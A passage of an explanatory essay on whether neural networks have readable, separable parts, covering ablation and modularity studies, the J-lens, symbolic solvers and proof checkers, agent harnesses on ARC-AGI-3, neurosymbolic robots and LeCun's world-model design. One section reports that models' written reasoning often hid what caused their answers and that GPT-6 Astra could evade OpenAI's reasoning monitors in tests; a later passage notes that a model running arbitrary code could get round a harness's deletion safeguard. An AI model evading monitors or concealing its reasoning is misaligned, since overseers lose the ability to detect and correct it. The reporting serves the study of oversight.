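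Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and measured again. Six well-known image-recognition networks were each more clearly divided into groups than at least 99 out of 100 shuffled copies.

The difference can be reliable but small. In one test, Filan and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, removed their weakest connections and divided each network into four groups of neurons. All ten divided more cleanly than every one of 320 shuffled copies. But on average, about 46 per cent of a group's connection strength still led to other groups, compared with 51 per cent in the shuffled copies. By contrast, almost no heat flows directly between rooms in Simon's nearly decomposable building. *Pruned Neural Networks are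 Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from the same project, called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Another approach is to disable some units and see which abilities suffer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six language models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1 per cent of units that mattered most. Two tasks from the same domain shared an average of 12.9 per cent of these units, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks from different domains. Disrupting the units for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain, but by only 2.5 points elsewhere. The separation was sharpest for language and weaker for physical reasoning, where accuracy fell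 by 16.0 points within the domain and 4.1 points elsewhere.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, got a more mixed result with three smaller models. They looked for units that were mainly active for one school subject, such as biomedicine or the humanities. None of the 939,008 units passed their threshold, even though a probe could identify the subject with over 85 per cent accuracy. Spanish, Chinese, English and computer code did have their own units, roughly 1 per cent of the total. Disabling the code units also lowered the models' scores on mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points, so this method could not have removed the ability to program without harming mathematics too.

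The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Han and colleagues chose units by their estimated effect on the answer, while Armstrong and colleagues chose them by average activity. A unit can be active for every subject but affect the answers much more in one. The studies also divided the domains differently and used models of different sizes.

Modules can also be spread across units in a way that both methods would miss. Suppose one task depends on a number a and another on b, and that one unit carries a + b and a second carries a − b. Disabling either unit harms both tasks. But the average of the two units is a, so subtracting that average from both removes a and leaves b intact. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations. They trained a network on 11 tasks, including pointing away from a stimulus and judging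 which of two stimuli is stronger. Disabling individual units scored 0.00 on their measure of how cleanly these two tasks could be disrupted separately, while disabling combinations scored up to 0.47.

Researchers' choices affect how many modules they find. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the units of a small language model into ten groups, one of which covered programming. When the researchers asked for twenty groups, programming split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. Both divisions may be useful, but the network doesn't determine which is right.

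None of this work found an interface in the engineering sense. The units for physical reasoning may be largely separate from those for language, but nobody has specified what passes between the two groups, so an engineer can't replace the physical reasoning units with better ones.

### Words a model is ready to produce

Because a language model works in words, its internal representations may be easier to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool developed at Anthropic for finding such representations, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It estimates how changes in the model's activations would affect the words the model later produces, averaged over many contexts. If a pattern of activations generally makes "Paris" more likely later on, the J-lens can show "Paris" even when the model hasn't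 written it.

The J-lens has an advantage over a probe because it measures effects from the start. But it averages over many contexts, so it may be wrong about a particular one. It is also limited to what the model could put into words. According to a blog summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers compare the representations it finds to the contents of conscious thought, which people can report and reason with, while most of their mental processing is automatic and inaccessible. If the comparison is right, the J-lens can't show most of the model's computation.

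The comparison comes from a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene helped develop. Dehaene and Naccache commented on the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with one of the researchers. The report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions, so their expert opinion is not a fully independent check.

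### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write a chain of thought before answering, and this text is the easiest evidence to read. It is part of the computation, since the model receives its own earlier words as input. But the text may leave out things that affect the answer.

Researchers can also use an intervention to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent, so someone relying on the reasoning would usually have missed the real cause.

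A model's written reasoning can help people catch misbehaviour even when it is incomplete, because the model may need to write down a complicated plan to carry it out. OpenAI uses other programs to monitor its models' reasoning for this purpose. When it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well such monitoring works compared with earlier models, as The Stack noted.

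OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors, though largely in tests that instructed them to try. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text, and thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. OpenAI was measuring its own model, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how well its models can evade monitoring.

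OpenAI says keeping a model's reasoning readable is a core research goal, but some design choices could make this harder. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before writing the next word. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They were less worried that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

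### Compared with asking MYCIN

MYCIN could list every rule that led to a conclusion. No method for explaining neural networks is nearly as complete. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese in a maze-solving network, and evidence that there were others. Probes detect only what researchers think to look for. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed more complicated than it was until someone probed for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

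MYCIN's explanations left out the medical reasons behind its rules, such as the damage to growing teeth that made tetracycline unsuitable for young children. A language model that rejects the drug for a six-year-old can easily state that reason, but it may have learned to state it separately from whatever made it reject the drug. A doctor could change the patient's age to thirty and ask again. If the recommendation changes, it depended on age, but the doctor still won't know whether tooth damage had anything to do with it.

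## Where do separate modules survive or return?

People who want a system with readable parts can look for them inside a trained network, or they can build separate parts around or beside it, as many developers do. Some of these parts are planners, solvers and proof checkers from symbolic AI, which stayed in use, usually without the label "AI". Most researchers gave up only the hope that written symbols alone would lead to general intelligence, although histories often say that they "abandoned" symbolic AI.

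### Tools that stayed in use

Conda, a program that installs software for Python programmers, uses a logic solver to work out which package versions are compatible. Suppose a user asks for package A, which needs package C and either version 1 or version 2 of package B, but C doesn't work with version 2 of B. The solver treats each possible installation as a statement that is true or false. A must be true, so C must be true, so version 2 of B must be false, which leaves version 1. If C also clashed with version 1, the solver would report that no solution exists.

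Amazon's cloud business uses a related kind of solver to check whether a customer's access rules could let a stranger read private files. By 2022, Amazon was running about a billion of these checks a day. Chip makers use model checkers and theorem provers to check circuit designs. Intel began using these tools more widely after a flaw in the Pentium's division circuit cost it 475 million dollars in 1994.

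All of these tools take symbols as input, because package versions, access rules and circuit diagrams are already written in an exact notation and don't have to be extracted from camera images. Etzioni's softbots had the same advantage in the 1990s.

### One agent, one game

Developers let a language model act by writing an ordinary program around it, called a harness, which sends the model its input and carries out the actions it outputs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, describes what one model did inside such harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

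One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. GPT-6 Astra played it in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. The loop in a harness of this type works roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, the current board and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed form that asks the harness to run some code.
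3. The harness runs the code in a closed-off part of the computer and adds the output to the record.
4. The model receives the longer record and either makes another tool call or chooses a move. After a move, the harness adds the new board and starts again.

Astra began tu93 by writing maze_solver.py, a program for finding its way around. It then wrote combat_solver.py for the guards and patrol_solver.py for the patrols. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared its predictions with what appeared on the board. Most of Shakey's levels have a counterpart here:

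| Job | Shakey | GPT-6 Astra playing tu93 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A formula translated from the experimenter's sentence | Inferred by the network from the game |
| World model | Formulas in a notation designed by SRI | Code and notes written by the network |
| Planning | STRIPS | Solvers the network wrote for this game |
| Detecting surprises | PLANEX, using the facts each step needed | sync_state.py and the network itself |
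| Carrying out actions | Action routines and the vehicle | The harness |

Anyone can read Astra's solvers, and a programmer could correct one without changing the others. But people can't read the network that controls when Astra uses them. Astra could also bypass or rewrite its solvers, whereas in Shakey the planner's code determined which plans were allowed.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize also scored Astra with two simpler harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets too long. Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

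Those two runs used different settings for how long the model reasons. With both at the maximum setting, the score rose from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent and the cost fell from 26,098 to 17,332 dollars. The network's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the surrounding program.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem in July. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's researchers examined its attempts and found that the harness was discarding its reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI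 had an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support it.

Engineers had traced a fault to one part and changed that part without retraining the model, but the repair made the system less readable. In the Standard harness, people could read the notes Astra passed to itself, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". With the Provider Adapter, much of what passes between moves is reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. Designers of self-driving cars face a similar choice when they add embeddings to a readable list of objects.

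A harness can also enforce limits that a model might ignore if they were only stated in a prompt. If the harness's code deletes a file only after the user clicks a button, the model can't bypass the click by generating an argument that the deletion is harmless. Engineers could check that small piece of code much as NASA checked Remote Agent's locks. But the guarantee covers only the methods the programmers anticipated. A model that can run arbitrary code might still destroy the file's contents by overwriting them.

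### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. After its source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the code proved him right about combining neural networks with symbols. He pointed to print.ts, a file with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and conditions nested twelve levels deep. He thinks that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky would have recognised this as classical AI, and that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

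Marcus is right if "neurosymbolic" covers any system that combines a neural network with symbolic rules. An obvious objection is that the network still makes the decisions that matter to a user, such as where the bug probably is and what code would fix it. MYCIN's rules contained the program's knowledge of meningitis, whereas branches that format a reply or handle an error contain nothing about the user's bug. One commenter on the post described the symbolic parts as mostly a filter that cleans up after wasteful generation. And if conditional statements around a network are enough, a photo app that uses a network to recognise faces is also neurosymbolic, which makes the term too broad to be very informative.

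The leak shows that the branches exist, but not how much they contribute to Claude Code's performance. Measuring that would require keeping the model and replacing the program around it, then doing the reverse. ARC Prize's results come close to this for a different product. Changing the harness moved Astra's score by 36 points, and with ARC Prize's own harness Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol had. So both the model and the harness can matter a great deal. But the better harness had a better memory rather than more rules about the games, which gives Marcus's explanation little support.

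Marcus himself calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess". To change a condition nested twelve levels deep, a programmer has to consider all the conditions that lead to it. The programmers who worked on XCON's symbolic rules had much the same trouble.

### A planner for the moves, a network for the arm

A robot experiment at Tufts University gives Marcus better evidence, because its symbolic part does the planning. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. The arm has to move a stack from the left platform to the right one without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

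One competitor was π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements. The researchers trained it further on 300 recordings, half of them complete games. They tested one version that was given only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" and another that was given the steps of a perfect plan one at a time.

The other competitor was a neurosymbolic system, which learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block. People labelled the transitions between states in these demonstrations, and the system did the rest:

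1. A logic solver worked out a set of operators, with preconditions and effects, that fit the labelled transitions.
2. A trained detector estimated the blocks' positions from the same two cameras that π0 used.
3. Metric-FF, an extension of the FF planner, used the operators to find a plan.
4. For each operator in the plan, a small network trained for that action moved the arm.

The system is modular and partly symbolic, but it learned both its operators and its movements. Nobody wrote the rule about larger and smaller blocks, so readable operators don't have to come from a programmer.

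| Task (success rate) | π0, one command | π0, perfect plan | Neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three-block game | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block game, not in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |

π0's additional training took about forty hours and 68.5 megajoules. The neurosymbolic system trained in 34 minutes on 0.85 megajoules, about an eightieth as much energy. In the three-block game, it used 0.83 kilojoules per attempt, compared with 7.96 for π0. These figures leave out the energy for π0's original training. Including it would widen the gap, although that training can also be used for many other tasks.

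The planner deserves less credit for the three-block result than one would assume from the headline. The game takes seven moves. An arm that succeeds at each move 87 per cent of the time, independently, will finish 0.87⁷ = 38 per cent of games, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time will finish 93 per cent. The actual rates were 34 and 95 per cent, so more reliable individual moves could explain most of the difference. The version of π0 given a perfect plan finished no games, and Duggan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to inaccurate movements.

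Choosing the right move mattered more with four blocks. Both versions of π0 tended to start with the first move of the three-block game, which is wrong for four blocks. One of them did so even though it was given the correct instruction.

The comparison took place entirely in simulation, on one puzzle with exact rules. π0's training also used a default setting meant for a different form of data, although the researchers report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomed the study but acknowledged that the system was purpose-built, whereas he wants a general one that can work out what each situation requires.

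Savings on physical robots have been useful but far smaller than eightyfold. *SkipVLA* (2026) uses classical planning to replace some of a VLA's steps. In three tasks of picking things up and putting them down, with twenty trials each, this cut energy use by an average of 52.4 per cent for one VLA and 29.1 per cent for another. These figures count only successful trials.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) tried a similar division of labour on household tasks. A network that handles images and text explores a simulated home and records only the facts that the task requires. A symbolic planner then uses those facts to plan the actions. The agents completed 94.5 to 99.5 per cent of tasks in one simulator and 90.3 to 97.8 per cent in another, and a small network with the planner was more reliable than a much larger one without it. In a real kitchen, the network would also have to identify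 details such as a spoon in the cup as relevant to the task.

With systems like these, people can read the plan, replace the goal, and find out whether a failure came from the detector, the plan or the arm. They can also prove that a plan follows from the operators. But an operator learned from fifty demonstrations may be wrong, and people can judge the networks that move the arm only by their success rates in tests.

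### Checking a proof from an unknown source

A proof checker can give a much stronger guarantee about an answer, even if a network that nobody understands produced it. Lean, a widely used one, requires every step of a proof to follow from earlier steps by a stated rule. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

1. a = 2m and b = 2n, by the definition of "even".
2. a + b = 2m + 2n, by substitution.
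3. 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), by the distributive law.
4. a + b is therefore even, by the definition again.

The checker compares each line with the rule meant to justify it. If a network had written 2(m × n) in the third line, the check would fail there. The checker applies the same test whether the proof came from a mathematician, a network or a lucky guess.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this arrangement on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A network proposed steps, a search tried combinations of them, and Lean rejected any step that didn't follow. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Marcus counts AlphaProof as neurosymbolic too, and the case is much stronger than for Claude Code because the symbolic part determines whether an answer is correct.

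A successful check shows that the proof is correct, but not how the network came up with it or whether the network will find the next one. MYCIN's record of its rules, by contrast, showed where a conclusion came from but couldn't guarantee that the conclusion was right.

People also still have to state the right theorem. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so by convention 3 − 5 is 0. An engineer who wants to prove that withdrawals can never push an account below zero might declare the balance to be a natural number. The proof is then easy and holds even for a customer who withdraws more than he has. The checker would accept it because every step is correct. For a request such as preserving an author's meaning, there is no formal statement to check.

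### A cost that training can't change

Yann LeCun has proposed a return to separate modules, nearly all of which would learn. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the results of different actions. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a cost module scores the predicted results, and a short-term memory keeps track of states and costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules for each task.

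The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers things like damage to the machine or breaking a built-in rule. The critic is trainable and predicts how much intrinsic cost will come later. The actor looks for the actions with the lowest total:

total cost = intrinsic cost of the predicted states + critic's estimate of later costs

A robot carrying soup might consider a short route past a child and a longer one around the table. If the world model predicts a possible collision on the short route, the intrinsic cost of that collision can outweigh the delay, and the robot takes the longer one. Unlike a training objective, this cost is still used after training, every time the robot chooses an action.

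The fixed cost is computed from the outputs of the learned parts, so if the world model fails to predict that the child will step forward, the short route gets a low predicted cost. The search can make this worse, because minimizing predicted cost tends to favor plans whose dangers the model underestimates. The critic can also be wrong, as it was in CoinRun. People still have to write an intrinsic cost that covers what they care about. Meta AI acknowledged that much of the design was undefined, including how to train the critic and how to build the configurator.

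LeCun has since left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris, according to *From language models to world models*, published by CNIL, France's data-protection authority. IBM reports that the company raised $1.03 billion.

The clearest test of the design so far is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), which trained a stack of world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The user supplies an image of the desired result. The top level plans towards it and passes its first predicted state down as a subgoal, and the lowest level produces the movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 73 per cent of the time with three levels, compared with 18 per cent for a single-level model.

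The higher levels kept track of the robot's position in the maze and dropped the positions of its legs, although nobody had specified this division. Details that change quickly are hard to predict far ahead, so training tended to remove them. The levels showed little of this division in tasks that involved moving objects, where nothing changed so much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues compared the system's plans for real robots with recordings of human operators and left control of a physical robot for later work.

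The experiment supports LeCun's ideas about world models and planning, but it doesn't test his fixed cost. H-JEPA's top level minimises only the distance between the predicted final state and the goal:

cost = ‖predicted final state − goal state‖²

No term penalises harm along the way. The same is true in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), where the models did control physical robot arms. Only models with at least two billion weights kept the gripper closed after grasping an object; the largest had eight billion. The paper describes the work as done at Meta, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presents it as AMI's.

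Even so, these systems have a separate goal, which people can change by supplying a different picture, without retraining the network. A picture of a cup on a shelf is easy to understand, but it can't express how fast the arm may swing past someone. The plan is a series of lists of numbers, which people can view only through another network trained to turn them into images, and nobody has a proof of what the arm will do. Replacing the perception module is harder than replacing the goal, because the world model has learned to predict that module's particular outputs.

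In the April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun asked why AI systems couldn't solve a new problem the first time "by searching for a solution". Five months later, Astra was writing search programs for games it had never seen. Those games have exact, fixed rules, so Astra's success doesn't answer LeCun's other question of why AI can't clear a dinner table.

### How far search gets without a network

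AlexNot, a program from 2026, has no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested it on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning a short program that makes few errors. If every red square moves to the right-hand edge, one short instruction covers all the pairs, while a list of the individual squares that changed would be much longer. AlexNot randomly changes its candidate programs, keeps the better ones and repeats. Hand-written pattern detectors guide what it tries.

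AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and 0.0035 cents' worth of computing per puzzle. ARC Prize lists scores of 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 per cent for the top three entries in its 2025 contest, at 20 cents per puzzle. AlexNot was therefore more than 5,000 times cheaper than entries with roughly similar scores. But the contest used private puzzles. Anyone can study the public ones while writing pattern detectors, so a public score may overstate a hand-built program's ability.

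Large learned systems do far better. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reached 68.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot passes the four tests about as well as any system could on these puzzles, since people can read the whole program it finds, edit a line and run it on the examples, but it still fails on most of the puzzles. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They combined AlexNot with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard.

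Another way to get readable programs is to have a network write them. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes Poetiq's system, which has GPT-5.2 write code for each puzzle, then runs the code, checks it and fixes the errors. Someone who doubts an answer can read the code to see which rule it applies, though how GPT-5.2 arrived at that rule remains hidden.
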